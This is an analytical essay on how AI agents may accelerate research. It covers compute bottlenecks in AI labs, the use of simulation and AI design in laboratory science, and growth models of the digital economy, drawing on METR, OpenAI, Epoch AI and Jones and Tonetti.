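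A proposed improvement to an AI training method may be only a few lines of code, but testing it means training a model and seeing whether the model gets better. The test requires no new physical measurement, though it can be one of the largest computations anyone runs.

Even small experiments can account for most of the cost of AI research. In a July study of how well AI agents optimize programs, METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds. Training times vary from run to run, so agents had to repeat each test many times, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs.

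METR also interviewed two prolific contestants, whose answers implied that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,400 of labour, for each 1% improvement. The best agents kept up with people on budgets up to about $3,000 but fell behind on larger ones. METR thinks its agents wasted experiments, but also that cheaper experiments probably would not have raised their largest speedup. These agents seem to have run short of ideas before computing power, though newer models may get further.

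At the other extreme, a company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before it learns whether a new method for training the largest models works. Companies try methods on smaller models first, and together those trials use a lot of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

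### Measurements from inside the laboratories

By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents had worked less in total than people. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of researchers by usage were using over $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025.

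OpenAI cautions that its supply of computing power also grew a lot over the period, so the extra experiments can't all be credited to agents. Over half of the agents' recent successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The company expects research as a whole to speed up by less than these figures, and it calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

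An episode at OpenAI in August suggests that researchers already had more experiments ready than chips to run them. On August 7 the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons. Over the next week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of the drop. We can't tell how valuable the other experiments were, since a company that has already paid for its chips will use them for almost anything.

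Anthropic's figures are also large and hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that staff thought Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. They consider the staff's estimate very likely too high.

In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR then assessed research acceleration inside Anthropic and published the result in November. But Globaia notes that the estimate was subjective and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

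### More researchers, the same chips

Suppose AI agents multiply the amount of research labour while the number of chips stays the same. Jones's formula for combining tasks, which economists call a constant-elasticity production function, can also combine these two inputs. If they are equally important, it becomes

pace of progress = (½ × C^θ + ½ × L^θ)^(1/θ)

C is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labour, human and AI together. Both equal 1 today, and θ is again the bottleneck parameter. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − θ), measures how easily one input can replace the other.

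When θ is below zero, L^θ shrinks toward zero as labour grows. With C still at 1, only the first term is left, so

ceiling = 2^(−1/θ)

Epoch AI used this kind of model to argue that software improving itself would soon stall. It had no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it used an estimate of 0.7 from US manufacturing, which corresponds to a θ of about −0.4. The table compares that value with a weaker bottleneck and with no hard bottleneck.

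| Research labour | Pace at θ = −0.4 (elasticity 0.71) | Pace at θ = −0.2 (elasticity 0.83) | Pace at θ = 0 (elasticity 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 100 times | 3.9× | 6.0× | 10× |
| 1,000 times | 4.9× | 10× | 32× |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6× | 24× | 1,000× |
| Unlimited | 5.7× | 32× | Unlimited |

These ceilings are lower than Jones's because the laboratory can't use the money it saves to buy more chips. At θ = −1, with half of research spending out of AI's reach, the ceiling is 2 instead of 4.

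The choice of θ makes little difference with ten times the labour, which gives a speedup of between 2.4 and 3.2 in all three columns. Even with the manufacturing figure for θ, a hundred times the labour would make AI research almost four times as fast for a while, before progress slowed as improvements became harder to find.

### Using fewer chips per discovery

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) is the most detailed reply to Epoch AI. It first objects to borrowing elasticities from other industries. Those estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changed by a factor of about two, and the table above applies them to changes of a thousand or a million. They also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. Estimates over longer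 periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms reorganize around whatever is plentiful. That reorganization may take years in factories, but fast AI researchers might do it in weeks.

Davidson also argues that labour can save computing power directly. With enough labour, a laboratory could design each experiment to answer more questions, use smaller models, stop failing runs early and optimize every piece of code. More efficient algorithms would also help. If a new method halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level, so the input that the formula holds fixed would in effect grow.

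But the experiments that matter may be those close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Suppose a company's computing power grows 2.5 times in a year and its biggest training run grows four times. The number of experiments it can do at 1% of that run's size then falls by 38%, however efficient the algorithms are. Davidson answers that such experiments have been getting scarcer for a decade without slowing progress, so they can't be very essential.

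That answer depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models, which Josephson, in a 2025 guest post for Epoch AI, called a key crux. The evidence so far is discouraging for Davidson. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others that put progress in training methods at 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times a year for small ones, so many of the gains might not have shown up in a small test. But the difference could reflect what people were looking for, since companies that planned to build bigger models had little reason to seek methods that only helped small ones.

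A reader commenting on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* raised a good historical objection to the model. In the 13 years to 2025, the computing power available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold, while research labour grew by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If θ were far below zero, AI companies should have run so short of researchers that extra chips were nearly useless, yet they kept buying them. Davidson accepted this as further evidence that θ is above −0.2 in the simple model. This is weaker evidence about a model in which near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, because their number has not grown in the same way.

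Davidson guesses that θ lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a ceiling below ten implausible. That is more a judgment about the answer than evidence for it. He gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could, within a year, match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. Most of the disagreement with Epoch AI is about changes this extreme, and AI research could move faster than it ever has with much smaller ones.

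### Estimates from the companies' own data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research instead of borrowing an existing estimate. Computing had become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, the two inputs should be good substitutes. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 contained 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

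Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, and any value above 1 means there is no ceiling. Their second model replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, and gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which input the model treats as scarce.

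The data are also poor. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they use for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments used nine times as much as the final training runs. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, but both could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time. They warn that this problem is especially serious for the second estimate.

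Computing power can hold research back even without a hard ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider the case where θ is 0 and computing power has about two-thirds of the weight in producing better algorithms. Adding labour alone then yields only about a third of the return from adding both labour and computing power, which is too little for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets to measure how much computing power matters. Such an experiment would settle more than further argument about manufacturing, but an AI company would have to agree to it.

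Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI progress already speeds up research enough to keep accelerating with no increase in staff or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. In their model, multiplying training efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index, and algorithms improve about as fast as research effort grows. Progress then keeps accelerating on its own if each additional point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

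Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the best Claude score rose by 16 points. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that time, as staff reported, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. The true figure may be lower, because staff probably overestimated the gain.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. A shortage of computing power would push it back down, but nobody knows when that would happen. Even the newer growth model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out the computing used for experiments, though the paper notes that it could become a bottleneck.

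### Who gets the chips

The same chips can train a model, search for a proof or answer a customer's question. When chips are scarce, their price rises and the highest-earning uses crowd out the others.

A shortage looked likely in May, when Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand was growing about tenfold. Demand was still between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, and one class of Nvidia's chips alone could supply between 500 million and 20 billion, with the lowest figure for the long inputs that agents often need. Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of the best models, which some people would pay while everyone else moved to smaller models. Smaller models are also improving quickly, so people who switch to them need not get worse results than they do today.

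This would affect digital fields very differently. If the price of computing doubled, an Erdős problem that cost $44,000 to settle would cost $88,000, and the solution would earn no more than before. Google's better scheduling function would become twice as valuable, because it saves computing power. A shortage therefore favours research on AI efficiency, kernels and chips. Companies that sell software can also bid for computing time with their revenue. Pure mathematicians can't do so easily, since anyone may use a theorem for free.

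Mathematicians have had a lot of computing power, largely because AI companies use hard math problems to test and advertise their models. The companies could withdraw it if they found a more profitable use for the chips. The speed of a digital field may therefore depend more on who benefits from its results than on how easily a computer can check them. Allocating chips by profit would also leave out much of the social value of research, since a freely available algorithm can help millions of people without earning its discoverer anything.

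AI agents also compete with experiments for chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. That share was probably tiny at first, but if it keeps growing, every extra agent will leave less computing power for testing what the agents propose, unless the company buys more chips.

### Chip factories and power plants

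Companies are buying a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put capital spending by the largest data-centre companies at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projected $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion for 2027. Plans that Fortune reported in October for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta total as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

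The parts of the system are growing at different rates, as the figures below show. The later figures come from Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page and its October analysis of chip sales.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for AI output, in tokens | About 10× | Epoch AI, May |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6× | Epoch AI, November |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4× | Epoch AI, November |
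| Total computing capacity | 2.6× | Epoch AI, November |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5× | Epoch AI, October |
| Capital spending by the four companies above | Up to 1.8× | Calculated from the plans for 2026 |

Capacity for running agents grew faster than total computing capacity, so hardware and software improvements can let the same number of chips run considerably more agents. But these improvements fell far short of the growth in demand that Epoch AI estimated in May.

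For now, a leading AI company can increase its computing power faster than the world's total supply grows by taking a larger share of that supply. Suppose a company has 10% of the world's AI computing power, and its computing power grows fourfold each year while the total grows 2.6-fold. It would have 24% of the total after two years and 86% after five. Well before then, its growth would have to slow toward the chip industry's rate. Epoch AI expects the top companies to reach much larger shares within a few years, and thinks that speeding up the whole chip industry to prevent this slowdown would require dramatic economic changes.

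The chip industry can't expand as fast as software because a new chip factory usually takes years to build and equip. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026 while customers were still asking for more.

Electricity is a separate constraint. A data centre that draws one gigawatt continuously uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 800,000 American homes. It needs power plants, transformers and cables, and the consent of people nearby. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Epoch AI's forecasts, collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, suggest that no site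 will be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, until the second half of 2027.

Still, the supply of computing power can grow unusually fast for a physical input. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a single year, and hospitals can't increase the number of patients available for clinical trials nearly that fast.

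## How digital gains reach laboratory and engineering fields

Fields that depend on patients, crops or prototypes also do part of their work on computers, so they can gain from fast digital research. Simulations can replace some experiments. Software can also help researchers choose experiments, analyse the results, run laboratory robots, or reuse a calculation from another field. The time saved depends on the physical work that remains.

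### Simulation

Engineers have been replacing physical tests with simulation for decades. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, launched in 1978, but only 11 for the 787, launched in 2004, because computers could rule out most of the weak designs. Yet the 787 took more than seven years to go from launch to first delivery, compared with four for the 767, largely because Boeing had trouble with its suppliers and a new way of building the aircraft.

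Simulation worked well for wings because physicists know the equations for airflow and engineers had decades of wind-tunnel measurements to test their programs against. Chemists often have less to work from. Tomašev and colleagues note that programs can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but confirming a prediction means making the crystal and measuring it. AI agents can write simulations quickly, but that doesn't necessarily make the simulations more accurate, and checking their accuracy requires measurements.

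### Hurricane forecasting

Hurricane forecasters can test a new model without running experiments because they have decades of storm records. They can train the model on older storms and test it on later ones, then check its new forecasts each day against the actual weather.

The US National Hurricane Center began working with Google DeepMind on AI forecasts in 2025, and DeepMind's model was among the most accurate at predicting storms' paths that season. One season has too few storms to measure the advantage precisely, but each new season adds evidence.

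People can use a better forecast immediately. If a three-day forecast became as accurate as a two-day one, a coastal town would have an extra day to prepare with the same confidence.

Satellites, buoys and aircraft still have to measure the atmosphere before each forecast, but governments already pay for these. The method works because a forecast doesn't change the storm, so old storms are a fair test. Past records can't test a new drug in the same way, because the drug is meant to change what happens to the patient and no records exist for a molecule that nobody has made.

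### Choosing which experiments to run

When no such records exist, AI can still help a laboratory choose better candidates to test. Many modern drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so researchers look for small proteins, called binders, that do the same. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed binders for 15 target proteins using specialized protein models that anyone can download. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 worked, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was 23% to 35%, depending on the Claude model and the set-up, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%.

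A laboratory needs about 80 tests to find ten binders at a success rate of 12.5%, and about 29 at 35%. The higher rate cuts the cost of testing by almost two-thirds, but it may not save time, because the laboratory can test all 80 designs in one batch and a batch of either size takes weeks. The project saves time mainly on design, which took Claude one or two days and would take a specialist weeks or months. It would save more if a better first batch made a second one unnecessary.

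Anthropic was testing its own product, mostly on well-studied targets, and the typical rate comes from a public database that includes other targets. A more direct comparison uses a single target, a protein called RBX1: 40% of Claude's designs worked in one set-up, compared with 3.7% of the entries in an earlier design competition. But none of Claude's 90 designs for another protein were confirmed to bind. A binder is also only the start of a drug, which must still be shown to be safe and effective in people.

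Predictions can also narrow a search too far. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, reports that AlphaGenome 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA, found 30% of the changes responsible for differences in immune cells in one benchmark. Its predecessor found 16%. A laboratory that tested only the changes that AlphaGenome 2 identified would still miss the other 70%.

In a protein design competition run by Anthropic and the testing company Adaptyv Bio, the organizers already use an AI prompt they wrote to choose which entries go to the wet lab (Torres (2026), in *No. 036*). A laboratory that selects candidates this way should also test a few of the rejected ones at random, because otherwise it can't find out what the AI wrongly turns down.

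### Data analysis

Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two instruments that a contract laboratory had used to check a chemical compound. One instrument shows where the hydrogen atoms sit in a molecule, and the other measures the sample's purity. Claude processed the two files in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement.

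Analysis can't have taken up most of those four days. Anthropic says a chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour per sample, but this laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on processing for each file from the first instrument. The delay came from other work in the queue and from a second measurement, which the laboratory made three days after the first to identify some unclear peaks. Claude suggested the same follow-up, but someone still had to add heavy water to the sample and run it again. Fast analysis would help most if it showed, while the sample was still at hand, that another measurement was needed.

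Claude at first misread that second measurement, reporting that all four unclear peaks had disappeared, then checked itself and found that only two had. People make such mistakes too. Torres reports that a World Bank team audited 110 published articles in economics and political science and found substantive coding errors in 26, although 85% were computationally reproducible. Rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty answer, so someone needs to check the results, and faster analysis produces more results to check.

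### Software for automated laboratories

Laboratories spend much of their time on things other than the experiment itself. At Ginkgo's lab, even the last three rounds took about 20 days each, although a plate usually needed only 20 hours. Software that orders supplies early and schedules shared machines could make rounds much shorter without speeding up any reaction. If it cut a round from 20 days to five, the laboratory could make four times as many successive improvements in a year.

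This helps only laboratories that have the robots. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says that automated laboratories are still limited mostly to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. A robot can move liquid between identical plastic plates by repeating one motion thousands of times, but to handle mice it would have to adjust to each animal's position. A better scheduling program can reach every suitably equipped laboratory in a day, while equipping another laboratory takes money, space and people who can repair the machines.

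### From particle physics to a forest

AI can also help researchers use a calculation that they didn't know another field had solved. Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, built a toolkit for this with Claude, which he describes in *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026). The toolkit is a collection of programs for exact calculation, many from particle physics, that an AI model can run and extend. The model plans the calculation, and the programs compute every number.

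Particle physicists have spent decades learning to solve difficult integrals that predict what happens when particles collide. Statisticians use similar integrals to compare two explanations of the same data. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten flips. A fair coin produces that exact sequence with probability 1/1,024. If the coin could have any bias, the probability averaged over all possible biases is 1/495, so the data favour a biased coin by about 2.1 to 1.

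Biologists do the same kind of averaging to decide which family tree best explains the DNA of several species. The integral is much harder, so for thirty years they have estimated it by random sampling. BootLoops can calculate it exactly for four species under simple models of how DNA changes, though the amount of computation rises steeply with more species.

Schwartz then had Claude look for problems beyond physics, and it found one in ecology. Stephen Hubbell had proposed that random births, deaths and migration alone could explain the changing mix of tree species in a forest. In 2005 Rampal Etienne published an equation for testing this, but it took too much computation to use at scale. Schwartz and Claude applied the calculation to tree counts from Barro Colorado Island in Panama and found that the mix of species there was changing 4.5 times faster than Hubbell's theory allows (Zinner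 2026, *The Grind Makes the Scientist*).

James O'Dwyer, an expert on the theory, was impressed by the calculation but told Schwartz that the result would likely "be met with a shrug by many ecologists", who had already seen, less precisely, that real forests change too fast for chance alone to explain. O'Dwyer suggested subtracting the theory's prediction from the data and studying the remainder, which might reveal the effects of competition and differences between species. He and Schwartz then built a model on that idea.

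In other fields too, the connections Claude found were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first, and experts had to steer the work toward questions that mattered in their fields, according to the summary of *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026). Schwartz counts 36 manuscripts in 18 fields from three months of work and is still exploring and checking them. So far this is good evidence that AI can move calculations between fields quickly, but weak evidence that researchers in the receiving fields will learn much from them.

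Judging the results may take longer than producing them. Schwartz could judge the physics results alone, and *Vibe physics* reports that working with Claude cut the time to finish a paper from the usual year to two weeks. Outside physics, each new field needs someone like O'Dwyer to judge the results.

The ecology project also depended on people who had identified and measured the trees in a 50-hectare plot on the island roughly every five years since the early 1980s. Exact calculation can extract more information from those surveys, but researchers still have to wait for the forest to change.

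### What scientists report

A September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT is the broadest yet of how these gains affect working scientists. Codreanu and colleagues analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, listed over 2,600 specialized AI models, and surveyed over 600 scientists. Scientists mostly used general models such as Gemini for analysis, programming and writing, and specialized ones to make predictions or generate data in their own field.

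The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but they spent part of that time checking its output. Of those who saved time, almost nine in ten spent more than a tenth of it checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking is left with just over five, unless the seven hours already exclude time spent checking.

About 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) also reports that nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint. In the physical sciences and engineering, about a third did. Scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on validation.

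These are self-reports, and the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Hall notes that the scientists also came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Usage logs give some independent support for the reports of checking, since Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise.

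The survey does not show how much the backlog is slowing scientific progress, because Codreanu and colleagues did not assess the quality of the hypotheses. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If many of the waiting ideas are small variations on known results, leaving them untested does little to slow progress.

### More laboratories or a longer queue

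Some expect cheap digital work to make laboratory capacity more valuable, so that investors and governments pay for more of it, while others expect it only to lengthen the queue for laboratories.

Better designs make each test more valuable. Suppose a test costs $500 and a company can earn $3,000 from each binder it finds. At a success rate of 12.5%, finding a binder costs $4,000 on average, so the company does not buy tests. At 35%, it costs about $1,430, and the company will keep buying tests as long as it can sell more binders. Contract laboratories would have a good reason to expand. But a company that needs only ten binders would buy about 29 tests instead of 80, so better designs can also reduce demand for laboratory work.

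Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without major investment, physical tests will stay expensive while ideas come to cost almost nothing to generate, so more ideas would wait for laboratory testing. They also note that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite better computational design. Clinical trials need volunteers, and more funding can't increase the number of people with a rare disease. AI could make recruitment harder, because treatments tailored to smaller groups leave fewer eligible patients for each trial.

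A longer queue of ideas has some value if the laboratory can tell which ones are good. Suppose one idea in ten is good and the laboratory can test ten a month. If it has 20 ideas, it can find at most two good ones. If it has 100 and ranks them perfectly, all ten tests succeed. If it picks at random, the extra 80 ideas don't help, because it finds one good idea on average in either case.

Both sides would predict that the backlog grows for the first few years, because new laboratories take time to fund and build, so its growth can't settle the disagreement. The following measurements, taken over several years, would be more informative.

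| Measurement | If investment follows | If only the queue grows |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on laboratory capacity | Rises most where AI has made design cheapest | Stays near its earlier trend |
| Price and waiting time for tests | Rise, then fall as new capacity opens | Rise and stay high |
| Experiments completed each year | Rise | Stay about the same |
| Confirmed results each year | Rise | Rise only if laboratories choose better ideas |

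How far digital gains reach will probably differ between fields. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell by several orders of magnitude because engineers could build better machines for a standard task. Protein-binding tests are also standard, and a company that expects a profit can buy more robots to run them. Clinical trials are limited more by time and the availability of patients. University laboratories may also fall behind company ones, since a grant does not grow when the experiments it pays for become more valuable.

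## What fast digital fields add to innovation in the whole economy

Digital fields add to the economy directly when people buy what they produce, and indirectly when other industries use it to improve their own products. Official statistics measure the direct sales much better than the indirect benefits.

### How big the digital part is

Statisticians sort research by company and industry, so no official figure shows how much of it is fully digital. Companies spent $722 billion on research and development (R&D) in the United States in 2023, according to *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, from the government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Manufacturers spent 55% of this. The other 45%, or $328 billion, includes spending by software and internet companies, contract laboratories and other service companies.

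American R&D, including the work of universities and government laboratories, totaled $937 billion in 2023, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Companies that mainly provide digital services therefore did less than 35% of it. Their true share must be well below that limit, because "professional, scientific and technical services", which includes contract laboratories, was one of the five industries that made up 80% of business R&D funding in 2022. FABBS's *New Report Reviews Changing R&D Landscape* (2025) lists the others as information, chemicals, computers and electronics, and transport equipment.

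A lot of digital work doesn't show up in these categories. NCSES assigns each company to one industry, according to the main business its research supports. If a carmaker spends 60% of its research budget on engines and bodies and 40% on driver-assistance software, the whole budget counts as car research. Likewise, the work of a drug company's programmers counts as drug research. Conversely, a software company that builds delivery robots may count as wholly digital. Business does most of the research in other rich countries too. Its share across OECD member countries was 73% in 2024, up from 67% in 2010 (OECD, 2026).

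The digital share of output depends mostly on how "digital" is defined. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts software at about 2% of US GDP. Eurostat's *ICT sector* puts information and communication technology at 5.5% of value added in the European Union in 2022. *Fact of the Week* (Ostertag, 2026) reports an estimate of 18% of US GDP for 2024, but it includes hardware makers and the physical infrastructure that digital services run on. The broad category in the OECD's *ICT value added* also covers electronics factories, telephone networks and media companies. Much of the activity in these broad categories has little to do with fully digital research, so 10% of output is a generous round figure for the sector that such research directly improves.

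### A tenth of the economy growing ten times as fast

A sector's direct contribution to growth is its share of output multiplied by its own productivity growth. If digital products make up 10% of the economy and productivity there grows 3% a year, they contribute 0.3 percentage points to the economy's growth. If AI raises the 3% to 30%, they contribute 3 points. The additional 2.7 points would more than double the growth rate of American income per person, which has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years.

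The gain lasts only if people keep spending the same share of their money on digital products. When software becomes plentiful its price falls, and people who already have enough of it would rather spend the savings on housing, care or holidays. The formula is

digital spending ÷ other spending = (its starting value) × q^θ

where q is how much digital output has grown relative to other output, and θ is the bottleneck parameter, applied here to products instead of research tasks. The table assumes that digital output grows 30% a year and everything else 2%.

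| | Poor substitutes (θ = −1) | In between (θ = 0) | Good substitutes (θ = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital share at the start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share after 5 years | 3.2% | 10% | 17% |
| Share after 10 years | 1.0% | 10% | 27% |
| Contribution to growth in year 10 | 0.3 points | 3 points | 8.2 points |

If digital products are poor substitutes for other things, after ten years they add no more to economic growth than they did before AI sped them up, because they are growing ten times as fast but their share of the economy is a tenth of what it was. People are still better off because they keep the gains from the earlier years, when growth was faster.

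Computers have followed the pessimistic column so far. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then dropped to 3.0% as prices fell faster than use grew.

AI may have changed this, at least for a while. Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Such a rise can reverse, as one did in the dot-com years, but an important new use for computing can first push computing's share up for several years. AI might do the most for research during those years.

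### What free software would be worth

Suppose software became free and unlimited tomorrow. In an economy that always needs software and everything else in fixed proportions, the people and machines that used to produce software could move to other work. Output would rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

where s is software's share of output. At a share of 2%, this is a one-time gain of 2.04%. When substitution is easier, the gain is larger, and the ceiling formula for a single research field gives its size, with the whole economy in place of the field.

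Jones and Tonetti use a stricter version in which the freed people and machines do nothing else. The gain in their version is smaller by exactly a factor of 1/(1 − s). The table compares the two versions for software and for a much larger case, in which AI does half of all paid work at no cost. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, so half of all paid work is about a third of the economy. A θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

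| Elasticity | Free software, people move to other work | Free software, they do not | Half of all work free, people move | They do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2.0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 2.9% | 0.9% | 78% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 2.0% | 125% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 8.4% | 6.2% | 406% | 238% |

Free software is worth only a few percent of GDP in most of these cases. Stanford economist Charles Jones, who wrote the paper with Christopher Tonetti, told alumni in May that infinite software would make Americans "just 2% richer". The slides are in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026).

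Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) uses the widely circulated estimate of a 19% gain from automating half of all work to argue that the effects will be modest. That estimate depends heavily on what the displaced workers do next. It assumes that a third of the economy's resources will sit idle, which seems too pessimistic. If the workers all found equally productive work elsewhere, the gain would be 78%, but that is too optimistic because a former accountant can't replace a machine or a piece of land, and retraining takes years.

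Both versions assume that the things software does today become free, but neither allows for new uses. The main hope for AI is that software will do things that only people can do now.

### Jones and Tonetti's model

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, machines take over more tasks as time passes. Companies give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Part of the economy's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines then take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. The tasks that people still do slow it down, because people improve slowly and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3, meaning that more output from automated tasks is a poor substitute for the tasks people do.

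Fitting the model to history required estimates of how much work machines had already taken over. OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, produced them by listing the essential tasks in several industries and estimating how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. In American private business as a whole, the share of automated tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year machines took over roughly 2% of the tasks people still did, and at the tasks machines already did, they improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

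If machines had kept improving but had not taken over any new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital. This supports the view that the number of tasks digital fields help to automate elsewhere matters more to the economy than how fast those fields advance.

Jones and Tonetti then project two futures, one in which AI continues the historical pattern of all private business and one in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

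| | AI continues past patterns | Every industry becomes like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income means the model's equations break down, but the direction is clear enough. When machines can do every task, nothing in the model limits growth. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. In the slower scenario, it takes about 75 years before anyone could tell from growth figures which of these two outcomes is coming.

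These estimates are preliminary and have changed. In the paper's earlier abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduced in February, machines had improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, but the March version lowered this to at least 3. By May, Charles Jones's slides showed growth reaching 13% instead of 9.6% in the faster scenario.

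The estimates also rely on an account of industrial history from an AI tool, Deep Research. If it overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum advantage of machines in private business would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper would lose most of its historical finding. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency, but this would not reveal a mistake that the tool makes every time.

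### Bottlenecks inside fields and between them

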